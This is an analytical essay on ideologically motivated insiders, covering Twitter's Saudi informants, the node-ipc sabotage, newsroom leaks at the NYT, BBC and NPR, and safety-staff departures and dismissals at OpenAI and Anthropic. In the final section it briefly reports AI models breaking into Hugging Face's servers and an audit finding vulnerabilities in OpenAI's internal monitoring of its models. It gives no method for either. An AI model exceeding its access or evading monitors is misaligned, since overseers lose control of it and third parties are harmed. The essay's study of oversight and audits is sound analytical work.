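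Ali Alzabarah, a Twitter engineer who kept the site running, had much broader access. The FBI alleges that he pulled data on more than 6,000 users in six months of 2015, according to BuzzFeed News. Twitter confronted him that December. He flew to Saudi Arabia the next day and has never stood trial.

Alzabarah's motives were mixed. He "felt deeply patriotic toward Saudi Arabia", according to Wired. In a note to a Saudi official, quoted by SecureWorld, he described a promotion at Twitter and said he was happier with the work he was doing for the official. But he wrote that he also wanted a permanent job that would secure his family's future. In another passage, he complained that he had expected help with a problem involving his father "at least for what we did for them", according to Middle East Eye's *How Saudi Arabia infiltrated Twitter with bribes and bling*.

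Alzabarah looked up thousands of users and Abouammo only a few. Their jobs could explain the difference better than their motives, which were loyalty for Alzabarah and money for Abouammo, because Alzabarah's work as an engineer let him extract data in bulk and Abouammo's as a partnerships manager did not. The consequences for users are also hard to trace to either man. At Abouammo's sentencing, a woman testified that Saudi authorities had detained and tortured her brother, a Red Cross worker, over a satirical Twitter account. The appeals court's opinion does not establish which employee's searches, if either's, had exposed him.

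Neither man acted on the kind of belief behind the petitions at Google and Microsoft, so monitoring staff activists would have missed both of them. BuzzFeed News quotes a former colleague of Abouammo who said nobody had warned Twitter's media staff that governments might approach them.

### An antiwar change to node-ipc

An open-source maintainer can do more damage through a widely used program than most activists can at work. In March 2022, Brandon Nozaki Miller maintained node-ipc, a small free program that lets other programs exchange messages. Developers downloaded it about a million times a week, often because larger programs included it automatically.

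Less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Miller published a version that guessed a computer's location from its internet address. If the computer seemed to be in Russia or Belarus, the program replaced the contents of its files with a heart symbol. Miller soon removed that code, and later versions instead put an antiwar message on users' desktops, which he described as nonviolent protest.

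The motive was plainly ideological, and the first version was sabotage. It was also indiscriminate, because internet addresses don't reliably show where someone is, and the code could harm Russians who opposed the war as easily as those who supported it. An anonymous poster claimed that the code had wiped an American human rights group's records of war crimes, but nobody has confirmed this.

Miller was not an employee, so node-ipc only partly resembles an insider case at a company. He could publish changes without anyone's approval, whereas large companies normally require a colleague to review code before release. As with Manning and Snowden, vetting at the start would not have helped. Miller had maintained the program for years, and the event that seems to have prompted the sabotage happened only days before it.

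### How the companies responded to dissent

After the disputes of 2018 and 2019, Google made dissent harder. Its executives ended the weekly meetings where staff could question them, restricted access to internal documents and discouraged political discussion at work, according to Fortune (2019). After Haugen's leak, Facebook limited who could read some internal discussion groups, according to Fox Business' *Facebook restricts employee access to some internal discussion groups*. It also introduced a system that reserved certain groups for staff who worked on safety. Employees pointed out that this would not have stopped Haugen, who had been one of those staff, The Verge (2021) reported. Robison (2022) reported in December that Meta, formerly Facebook, had also issued rules on which subjects staff could discuss at work. In May 2025, Microsoft began blocking some internal emails that contained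 words such as "Gaza" and "Palestine", saying it wanted to reduce political messages to large numbers of staff.

Restricting access to documents could reduce leaks, because fewer people would have anything to leak. But restricting discussion makes it harder to object openly, which could push a determined employee toward the press. The best available comparison is between Maven and Google's 2026 agreement to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that around 1,000 employees signed a letter against the new deal, or about 0.5% of Alphabet's staff, compared with nearly 5% for Maven. Google went ahead with the deal.

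Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned from Google over Maven, told the reporter that the company had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organizing harder. She also blamed layoffs and cost-cutting for weakening employees' influence. Several rivals had accepted similar terms from the Pentagon, so Google had less reason to give way. Any of these changes could explain the smaller protest, but Nolan's account is anecdotal, and she had left Google years earlier.

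There is even less evidence about leaks, because neither Google nor Meta has published the number of leaks before and after its new rules. Despite Google's restrictions, news of the 2026 deal leaked before the company had told its staff, and close to 600 employees soon signed the letter. One Google DeepMind researcher said many colleagues still hadn't heard about the contract because Google never clearly announced it.

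## Newsrooms and the leaking of their own internal material

In several of these disputes, technology workers took their evidence to reporters. News organizations also have internal leaks, and they are a useful comparison with AI labs because their staff have strong reasons both to disclose secrets and to keep them. Many people go into journalism because they think the public needs accurate news, and editors hire them partly for that commitment. Much of the job is publishing what powerful people would rather hide. But journalists also promise some sources anonymity, and a few have gone to jail to keep that promise. Judith Miller, then a New York Times reporter, spent 85 days in jail in 2005 for refusing to testify about a source, and agreed to testify only after the source released her from her promise.

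A newsroom has two kinds of secret. Some are internal to the employer, such as drafts, memos, audience figures and arguments between colleagues, and leaking them mainly embarrasses the organization. Others are essential to the journalism, above all the identities of confidential sources. A committed journalist might think that telling outsiders about a flawed draft serves the public, but that naming a source would be unforgivable.

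### The New York Times's unaired podcast

In December 2023, a New York Times article by the correspondent Jeffrey Gettleman and two freelancers said that Hamas had used sexual violence systematically in its attack on Israel that October. Staff at *The Daily*, the paper's main podcast, planned an episode based on the article for January 9. As doubts about the evidence grew, producers shelved the first script and drafted a second with major caveats. Neither version had aired when The Intercept's *New York Times Puts “Daily” Episode on Ice Amid Internal Firestorm* (2024) revealed the dispute, citing newsroom sources.

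Joe Kahn, the executive editor of the New York Times, told staff that outside media had gained access to "confidential planning documents and draft scripts", but officers of the paper's union said that nobody had leaked any materials, according to NPR's *Newsroom at 'New York Times' fractures over story on Hamas attacks* (2024). The Intercept's article describes the scripts without quoting them, so its sources may have handed over copies or only described what was in them. Either way, they disclosed their employer's secrets, but the article did not expose any of the paper's confidential sources.

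*New York Times bosses seek to quash rebellion in the newsroom*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima, describes how Charlotte Behrendt, a lawyer by training who ran the paper's internal investigations, questioned about 20 employees. She asked for the names of people in a chat group for Middle Eastern and North African staff, and asked some employees to name colleagues who had discussed concerns about the article. One employee had complained about the article in a letter to the standards department, an official channel for such concerns. Behrendt obtained the letter from someone else, called the employee in and asked whether anybody had helped to write it.

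The New York Times Guild filed a grievance on March 5, 2024, accusing the paper of discriminating against staff of Middle Eastern and North African descent. According to The NewsGuild of New York's *The New York Times Guild files grievance over harassment, discrimination of members* (2024), the union objected that investigators had asked employees for their opinions of the coverage and for private messages from their personal devices. Bill Baker, a union officer, said the inquiry had created an environment in which "no one feels safe to raise internal concerns". The Times denied singling anyone out over ethnicity or associations. Even if that is true, questioning someone about a letter to the standards department could teach other employees that official complaints are risky.

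Times journalists also have less freedom to protest than most technology workers, because the paper wants readers to see it as impartial. In 2023, Kahn and the opinion editor said they would not tolerate journalists joining protests against the paper's coverage. Jazmine Hughes, a magazine writer, received a warning for signing a letter about the paper's coverage of transgender people, and resigned "under pressure" after signing a later petition about Gaza. An employee who thought the podcast's managers were ignoring a serious error could complain internally or resign, but could not easily organize a public petition like the one at Google over Project Maven.

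On April 15, Kahn told staff that the inquiry had ended without a "definitive conclusion" about how the breach occurred. He said it had found gaps in how the paper handled confidential material, and that editors had taken steps to close them. The same day, The Intercept published a leaked memo in which the Times told journalists to restrict their use of words such as "genocide" in stories about Gaza, according to its article *New York Times Brass Moves to Stanch Leaks Over Gaza Coverage* (2024).

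Nobody has publicly identified the podcast leakers, so their motives are uncertain. Some staff thought the paper's coverage favored Israel, and a leaker may have wanted to change that. But an unnamed employee quoted by The Intercept complained about fact-checking, which is a professional objection rather than a political one. Doubts about the article had some basis, since the Times itself reported in March that new video undercut one account in it, in which an Israeli military paramedic described the sexual assault of two teenagers. The paper continued to stand by its reporting. A journalist could have leaked for either reason or both, and even a full confession might not show how much each one mattered.

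### The BBC memo

Michael Prescott, a former political journalist, spent three years as an outside adviser to the committee that oversees the BBC's editorial standards. After his last meeting in June 2025, he wrote a 19-page memo arguing that managers were failing to deal with serious errors. It relied heavily on internal reviews by David Grossman, a former BBC reporter. Its first example was an edition of the program *Panorama* that had joined two parts of Donald Trump's speech of January 6, 2021, so that he seemed to call directly for violence. The committee had discussed Grossman's findings in January and May 2025, and managers had defended the edit.

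Prescott sent the memo to the BBC's board, and then to the media regulator, Ofcom, and the government department responsible for broadcasting. In *Oral evidence* (2025) to Parliament's Culture, Media and Sport Committee, he said he had hoped someone senior would have a "quiet word" with the BBC. By his account, the memo was in the Daily Telegraph about six days later. Reuters' *What are the key claims made in the leaked internal BBC memo?* (2025) reported that the BBC's director general, Tim Davie, and its head of news, Deborah Turness, resigned on November 9. According to The Desk (2025), Turness said that leaders in public life must be "fully accountable" but denied that BBC News was institutionally biased. Prescott told the committee that he agreed it was not institutionally biased and that he took no pleasure in the resignations.

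Prescott also told the committee that he had not leaked the memo, had shared it only with its official recipients and did not know who had passed it on. In *If Michael Prescott didn’t leak the BBC bias dossier to the Telegraph*, Ball cites several unnamed sources who said Prescott was not the direct leaker. The official recipients were the 14 board members and senior people at Ofcom and the department. The Telegraph said the memo was circulating in government, so more people may have had copies. The chair, Samir Shah, announced a leak inquiry, but the BBC does not seem to have published the findings.

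The leaker may therefore have been a civil servant or a regulator who had never worked in a newsroom. The motive is just as uncertain, because a person who wanted better journalism, disliked the BBC's politics or wanted Davie's job to become vacant would have had a reason to send the memo to a newspaper.

Public argument has focused on Prescott's motives, which are a separate matter. He said he would have complained just the same if the BBC had misrepresented Kamala Harris instead of Trump. Rupa Huq, a Labour member of the committee, replied that his examples all seemed to come from one political perspective. Caroline Daniel, the other outside adviser, called the memo a personal account and thought the BBC had taken impartiality extremely seriously. Cyprus Mail's *BBC is not institutionally biased says author of explosive memo* (2025) reports that some commentators accused Prescott of mounting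 an ideological attack with Robbie Gibb, a board member and former Conservative communications chief. Both men denied it, and Gibb told the committee he had not known the memo would leak.

The memo contained the employer's secrets, mainly confidential criticism of programs the BBC had already broadcast. It caused the corporation enormous trouble but, as far as is known, didn't endanger any source. Shah admitted to the committee that the BBC should have pursued the *Panorama* error in May, but it apologized only after the Telegraph had published its stories and about 500 complaints had arrived. As at Microsoft that year, a leak to the press got results faster than internal complaints.

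Shah seemed resigned to leaks in general. "We are a journalistic operation and it does not surprise me that we leak," he said, though he considered this one very serious. Caroline Thomson, another board member, joked that leaks could be a test of how good the BBC's journalists were. The head of an intelligence agency would be unlikely to say either thing to a parliamentary committee.

### Uri Berliner's essay

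On April 9, 2024, Uri Berliner criticized NPR, the American public radio network, under his own name in an essay for The Free Press, an online magazine. He was a senior business editor at NPR and had worked there for 25 years. He argued that a rigid progressive outlook had distorted NPR's coverage and led the public to lose trust in it. He said he had tried for more than seven years to raise the problem internally, and he circulated an email he had sent to newsroom leaders after the 2016 election.

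NPR suspended Uri Berliner, a veteran editor, for five days without pay for working for another outlet without permission. It also accused him of releasing confidential figures about its audience, but he dismissed the figures as "essentially marketing material", according to Michigan Public's *NPR suspends veteran editor as it grapples with his public criticism* (2024). He did not appeal, and he resigned five days after the suspension began. He said he could not work under a chief executive who had disparaged him, Michigan Public's *NPR editor Uri Berliner resigns with blast at new CEO* (2024) reported.

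Editor & Publisher's *The real reason NPR squashed Uri Berliner* argues that he had clearly broken the rule on outside work, but that this was not the main reason for his punishment. But NPR approved a television interview he gave on the day the essay appeared, on condition that he speak only about his own experience and share no proprietary information. This suggests NPR was willing to tolerate some public criticism, although by then a refusal would have achieved little.

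Berliner's essay was open dissent, and breaking a rule on outside work does not make someone an insider threat. The audience figures are harder to classify because he published information that NPR considered confidential, but the harm was slight. His reasons fit the idea of an ideological contract. He called NPR "a national trust" and thought its mission gave it a greater duty to be fair than other news organizations had. He objected to the politics he saw around him, so a survey designed to find staff who shared the newsroom's dominant convictions would have missed him.

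Many of Berliner's colleagues were furious. Several said they would no longer work with him because they could not trust him to keep their private thoughts about stories to himself. Berliner replied that he had not disclosed any private conversations. Yet much of what the public knows about his punishment comes from another NPR journalist, David Folkenflik, to whom he gave a copy of the disciplinary letter. Few employers would pay a member of staff to report on a colleague's confidential personnel dispute. Under NPR's rules for covering itself, no company official or news executive reviewed Folkenflik's articles before publication.

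### Which secrets conviction protects

All three disclosures revealed the employer's secrets but no confidential sources, even though the people involved had strong views and, in two cases, were angry about particular stories. One explanation is that belief in journalism makes people less secretive about their employer and more protective of their sources. Journalists who think the public deserves to know how the news is made may see little wrong in describing a bad script. Their belief in journalism also gives them a reason to protect sources, because people will stop talking to reporters who cannot keep a promise.

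There are also more ordinary explanations. Far fewer people know a source's name than know about a row over a podcast, and a journalist who exposed a source would probably never work in the profession again. Exposure would also rarely help the leaker's cause. In the best-known American example of a newspaper breaking such a promise, editors made the decision, not a rogue employee. In 1982, editors at two Minnesota newspapers overruled their reporters and openly named Dan Cohen, a Republican campaign adviser who had supplied damaging court records about an opposing candidate.

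The line between the two kinds of secret is also not always clear. Kahn told the Wall Street Journal that leaking a draft damaged the trust that editing requires, and Berliner's colleagues made a similar complaint. If reporters stop voicing doubts because they expect them to be made public, the journalism gets worse. Managers have an interest in describing their embarrassment as harm to the mission, but at NPR ordinary journalists were among those who objected.

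Three cases are very weak evidence for a general rule, and in two of them the leakers' identities and beliefs are unknown. The cases also became famous because they caused public disputes. They do not rule out the possibility that a journalist has exposed a colleague's source out of political conviction, since a quiet betrayal might never come to light. Estimating how often newsroom staff leak would require a count of leaks across many organizations, including trivial ones, and some way of learning the leakers' motives.

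The cases suggest why leakers in newsrooms may feel safe. The Intercept and the Telegraph kept their sources' names secret, so people who leaked from newsrooms received the same protection that journalists give other confidential sources. Berliner, who criticized his employer under his own name, is the only person known to have been punished over any of the three disclosures.

If the distinction holds at AI labs, an employee who fears the theft of model weights might leak an embarrassing memo about safety testing but still protect the weights as carefully as a reporter protects a source. An open-source advocate would have less reason to protect them.

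## Safety staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2023–2026

AI labs employ safety staff to find out how their models could go wrong. These employees study how models reason, test safeguards and sometimes share their findings with outside researchers. Many took the job because they fear an AI catastrophe, so they are more likely than most staff to believe that the company owes loyalty to a cause. They also need wide access. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* that OpenAI told CBS News its safety teams see internal information that requires deep trust. If strong beliefs lead lab staff to misuse their access, these teams are one of the first places to look for it.

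### The removal of Sam Altman

In 2023, OpenAI was still controlled by a nonprofit board whose formal duty was to make sure that advanced AI benefits humanity, even at investors' expense. On November 17, four of the six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive; Helen Toner, a policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur. Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism, and many commentators saw the removal as an attempt by ideologically motivated directors to stop a company that the directors thought was moving too fast.

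The people involved mostly denied this. Toner wrote later that month that the directors had not wanted to slow OpenAI down and had acted because they could not supervise the company properly. In 2024, she said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety procedures and that directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had wanted Altman gone for at least a year and had written a 52-page memo accusing him of a pattern of lying. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI found that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about safety or the pace of development.

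All of these accounts come from interested parties. The directors would have looked reckless admitting that they acted on doctrine, and the law firm reported to a new board that wanted to end the dispute. But people on opposite sides agree that the main issue was whether the directors could trust Altman. The directors' beliefs about AI probably mattered less directly, by giving those who thought the technology could be catastrophic more reason to worry about misleading answers on safety.

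Altman's removal as chief executive would not have been an insider act even if belief had been the only motive. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, and Sutskever gave his memo to people entitled to read it.

Within days of Altman's removal, about 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned, according to an online discussion, *Just to clarify*. Sutskever signed it too and said he regretted his part in the removal. Altman was back within five days.

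About 90% of OpenAI's staff signed a letter opposing the board, whose purpose was to put the mission ahead of profit. That is good evidence against the idea that safety doctrine controlled the company, because a workforce governed by fear of AI might have been expected to back the board. But it doesn't show that the signers had no strong beliefs. Their letter accused the board of undermining the mission. Many also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging for employees to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Refusing to sign would have been awkward when almost everyone else had signed.

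Support for Altman was weaker in at least one group. Someone in the same discussion pointed to an OpenAI paper with ten authors on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Nine of the ten still worked at the company, and five of those nine had signed. Nine typical employees would produce so few signatures by chance only about once in 170 times. However, the person who raised the point may have chosen the paper because the missing names stood out. With so few people, this is only weak evidence that researchers close to safety work doubted Altman more than their colleagues did.

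Both sides in the crisis held strong views about OpenAI's purpose. The employees who lost confidence in their leaders dissented openly in the staff letter and threatened to resign.

### The dismissals of Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov

In April 2024, OpenAI fired two researchers for allegedly leaking information, as first reported in The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the Sutskever ally, belonged to the superalignment team, which sought ways to control AI systems more capable than people. He had previously worked at a charitable fund linked to effective altruism. Pavel Izmailov worked on AI reasoning and had spent some time on the safety team, according to The Decoder. Silicon UK reported that OpenAI had carried out an internal investigation, but that it was unclear what the two men had allegedly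 leaked.

In a podcast interview that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need in the future and had sent it to three outside researchers for comments. He said this was normal practice and that he had first checked the document for sensitive material. By his account, OpenAI objected to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028, which he thought the company had already made public.

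Leopold Aschenbrenner also described an earlier dispute over a memo he sent the board, which warned that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing model weights or research secrets. He said the company later told him the memo was the reason it was firing him rather than giving him a warning. OpenAI replied that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure. The public has the details only from his account, which thezvi's commentary on the case, *OpenAI #8*, qualifies with "at least according to Leopold".

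Even by his own account, Aschenbrenner gave an internal document to outsiders without clear approval from OpenAI. That puts him on the disputed rung for sharing with an outside body. If colleagues routinely sent drafts to outside researchers, he had reason to think he had permission. His motive was less ideological than Frances Haugen's at Facebook. He says he wanted comments on a plan, whereas she wanted to expose her employer.

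Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI accused of leaking, had written a memo urging the company to guard its weights more closely. This fits the pattern suggested by the newsroom cases, in which people protect the secrets they think matter most. But without the document he shared or the investigators' findings, outsiders cannot check whether it was as harmless as he says. Izmailov's case is even less clear because neither the alleged leak nor his reasons are public.

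### Resignations and the right to criticize

A month after those dismissals, Sutskever announced he was leaving OpenAI. Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team with him, followed immediately with a post that began "I resigned", Fortune (2024) reported. Riley quotes Leike's complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had promised the team, when creating it in 2023, a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but Leike said his staff had struggled to get enough. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered that making a new technology safe for the first time "isn't easy", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024).

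Leike's departure closely matches what Thompson and Bunderson called the breach of an ideological contract. OpenAI had made a specific promise to a cause, and Leike, a committed employee, concluded that the company had not kept its promise. He objected, left and publicly explained why. He then went to Anthropic to do similar work, which let him serve the cause without breaching trust. A researcher whose skills were in less demand might not have had that option.

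Around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August 2024, and Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for human-level AI, resigned that October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left in the spring, told Fortune (2024) that he thought OpenAI was fairly close to building human-level AI and not ready to handle it, and that he suspected many of the others who left shared this view. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks. His doubts predated the board crisis, but the removal of three safety-minded directors helped confirm them.

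These departures also cost OpenAI experienced colleagues who could have taken a worried employee's concerns to management.

In May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign and expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to the shares, but Vox then published company documents that contained the terms and carried his signature. OpenAI released former employees from the agreements and said it had never taken back anyone's shares.

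Whoever gave Vox those documents probably broke a promise of confidentiality, and the disclosure led to a change within days. The leak concerned how OpenAI treated its staff and contained nothing that would help anyone build or steal a model. The agreements may have made the leak more likely, since they barred former employees from complaining under their own names.

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes that the signers accused OpenAI of recklessness but gave few details. All the current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. The signers showed restraint by complaining about secrecy rules without publishing the secrets, though the resulting vagueness may have frustrated readers.

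The letter's signers made four demands. They wanted companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risk, set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent body, and allow open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish staff who publicly share "risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024).

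That last demand would move some leaks to a lower rung, because an employee who had tried the official channels could publish confidential evidence of a danger without breaking the rules. The signers argued that whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Reality Winner faced a similar gap at the NSA. But employees would largely judge for themselves whether "other processes have failed", and someone who thinks catastrophe is near may decide that a process has failed when managers have considered the complaint and disagreed with it. The letter did say that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, which would presumably rule out leaking model weights.

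### Jacob Coxon and the pressure from inside

The departures continued in 2026. Platformer revealed in February that OpenAI had dissolved its seven-person mission alignment team, which was meant to keep the company's work true to its founding purpose (Tech Brew, 2026). The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, said its research was "wrapping up" and became chief futurist. Facebook's decision to dissolve a similar team had led Frances Haugen to contact a reporter, but no leak on the scale of hers is known to have followed at OpenAI. Around the same time, Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter that included the line "The world is in peril", according to 10News. Sharma also wrote that it was hard to make sure principles really guided an organization's actions.

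Jacob Coxon made a sharper public attack when he left Anthropic on September 7. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) describes his long social media post, in which he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful. He urged researchers at other labs to consider whether to demand different conditions.

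Two senior colleagues still at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, said there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads a team that works on overseeing models' internal reasoning, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said he was posting in a personal capacity.

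These employees have extensive access and a strong fear of AI, yet they stay in their jobs and post under their own names, which is some evidence against the view that such fear leads to betrayal. They may do so partly because the fear is close to official opinion at Anthropic. An employee there can say that AI might kill everyone without contradicting the company's leaders, so saying it openly is less risky than it would be elsewhere. In Besley and Ghatak's terms, the employee's mission and the employer's are well matched.

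However, Coxon agreed with his colleagues only about the danger, not about whether Anthropic should be racing to build the technology. Someone who shared his view and was more willing to break rules could think sabotage was justified, even though the company's leaders held the same beliefs about the risk. Nobody is known to have accused Coxon of taking confidential material. On the ladder of acts, his counts as resignation with a public explanation, and Hubinger's and Marks's count as open dissent.

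Staff have also tried to change policy without leaving. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 backed the "pacing the frontier" petition. This seems to be the July statement on slowing AI development that some of the labs' leaders signed. Signing it took little courage at those companies, but it let employees act on their fears together.

Curi reports that a small group of leading researchers has more influence than such petitions suggest. Brockman canceled a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group after some researchers openly criticized the group. Employees also say they helped persuade OpenAI to support a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent audit bill in California. An unnamed source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" the company.

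The researchers can do this because they are hard to replace. Labs have offered the most sought-after scientists hundreds of millions of dollars in pay, and an investor in OpenAI told Curi that chief executives have to take safety seriously to keep them. A scientist who can change company policy by threatening to leave would be foolish to risk prison by stealing something. Hirschman's argument that people choose voice when it seems likely to work therefore applies especially to the best-paid researchers at these labs.

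It applies less well to everyone else. A program manager or a junior engineer may share the same beliefs and have access to many of the same systems, but be unable to frighten the chief executive. How much the researchers achieved is also uncertain. OpenAI attributes its policies to what it has learned about its own technology, and Curi's sources say that executives were already adapting to political hostility and a series of safety incidents. If employees come to believe that they never had any real influence, they may have less patience with official channels.

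### OpenAI dismisses three safety staff

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired two safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and a program manager on the safety team, Jasmine Wang. All three had helped write a July 2025 paper on reading a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it produces before it answers. The paper argues that this method can help people spot dangers but warns that it is imperfect and may be fragile, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026).

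The dispute grew out of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak was METR's technical point of contact and that Balesni also worked on OpenAI's own investigation. In a separate project from July 21 to August 11, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its models internally. METR found vulnerabilities in the version it examined. OpenAI told METR that it had patched the ones affecting its current system, but METR did not check this.

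METR published a detailed report on the Hugging Face incident in late August. On September 1, The Information published an article about OpenAI's latest model, Astra, and a secret technique that was raising security concerns. The technique reportedly improves the model's performance but leaves less of its reasoning visible to people. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and began looking for its source, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting.

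Later that month, OpenAI's security staff called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Some of them had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher outside the company. OpenAI suspected them of telling Greenblatt about its internal model designs. The New York Times had also asked for messages from employees' own devices when it investigated the leak about its podcast. Both companies angered some of the people whose concerns they said they wanted to hear.

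OpenAI has explained the dismissals only in general terms and has not said publicly what information it accuses the three of mishandling. Its first statement, quoted by Riley, said that they had broken its rules on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". After the three published a letter on October 8, OpenAI called the matter a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reported that the company said it had investigated thoroughly. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It considered Signal an unapproved tool but said that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

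In their four-page letter, the three researchers denied being the source for The Information's article or doing anything improper in their dealings with METR. They said that Balesni's job included work with other companies on keeping AI models open to monitoring, and that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or reducing outside auditors' access.

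In separate posts, each gave a different account of what OpenAI had objected to.

| Employee | OpenAI's objection, as the employee describes it | The employee's reply | Evidence that would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job | His messages to METR and the terms of its investigation |
| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organizations | The work was part of his role, and he removed sensitive details | The material he shared and any approval for it |
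| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked | Email logs and her request to the IT department |

Korbak says OpenAI told him its reason only in conversation. OpenAI has not publicly linked the dismissals to METR. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI objected to how Korbak handled particular information and he took this as an objection to his contact with METR in general.

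### Weighing the two accounts

The three had a plausible ideological motive to leak. They had argued publicly that people should be able to read a model's reasoning, and their employer had built a model whose reasoning was harder to read. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) describes them as having fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible. If they saw Astra as a betrayal of that cause, the theory of ideological contracts predicts that they would try to repair the damage, and telling a sympathetic outsider would have been one way to do it.

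But a motive isn't evidence of an act. Anyone looking for the source of the article about Astra would begin with staff who had objected to designs like Astra's, just as Army counterintelligence at Los Alamos began with J. Robert Oppenheimer's communist friends. Investigators who start with critics will find more rule-breaking among them than among other staff, even if both groups break rules equally often. OpenAI's public statements don't accuse the three of giving anything to The Information, so investigators may have found something other than the source of that leak.

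The disappearing messages are also ambiguous. An employee doing assigned work has little reason to conceal it, and deleting messages prevents the company from checking them. But people who handle secrets sometimes delete messages to protect those secrets. Sutskever testified that he sent his memo about Altman by a form of disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. Greenblatt has worked for Redwood Research, METR's partner in the monitoring project, so some of the chats may have concerned approved work. OpenAI has not said whether they did.

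The timing of the dismissals doesn't settle the question either. OpenAI dismissed the three about five weeks after METR published its report, as one would expect if the company was punishing them for helping its critics, but also a month after the article about Astra, as one would expect from an honest leak investigation.

If OpenAI's suspicions are correct, Korbak and Balesni gave confidential research to an outside body without permission. That is the same level of breach as Aschenbrenner's, but the harm could be greater because details of a model's design might be very valuable to a competitor. Even a trustworthy recipient can lose a phone or be hacked. If Korbak and Balesni did it because they thought the world needed to know how Astra worked, they were ideological insiders. Wang's case would be different, because reading an executive's email without a work reason is misuse of access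 but does not show the motive.

If the researchers' account is correct, none of the three was an insider threat. Korbak and Balesni were doing their jobs, and Wang still had access that she had tried to give up. OpenAI would then have treated contact with auditors as disloyalty, much as employers have sometimes treated organizing or protest as a security problem. The dismissals might still have resulted from an honest misunderstanding about what managers had approved.

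In an intermediate case, an employee might have had permission to speak to METR but broken the rules by using Signal, or by mentioning a detail the permission did not cover. Companies can reasonably discipline people for that, but using the wrong app for an approved conversation falls well short of the betrayal of trust that makes someone an insider.

The deciding fact for Korbak and Balesni is whether they gave anyone confidential information that their assigned work did not permit them to share. The best evidence would be the messages, compared with the written terms of METR's work and any instructions from managers. If the relevant messages have disappeared, METR and Greenblatt could say what they received, though both have an interest in the answer. For Wang, it matters whether she opened the executive's email after she no longer needed it for recruiting. To find out whether OpenAI was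 also retaliating, an outside reviewer would need to know how it treated other employees who used Signal or kept old access but had not criticized the company.

Being worried about safety would probably not be enough to protect the researchers legally. Since January 2026, California has protected certain safety employees at AI labs who report a serious danger to the authorities or to suitable people within the company. METR and outside researchers like Greenblatt are not government authorities, so an employee who takes a concern to them depends largely on the employer's permission, even though outside safety researchers may understand the problem better than a regulator.

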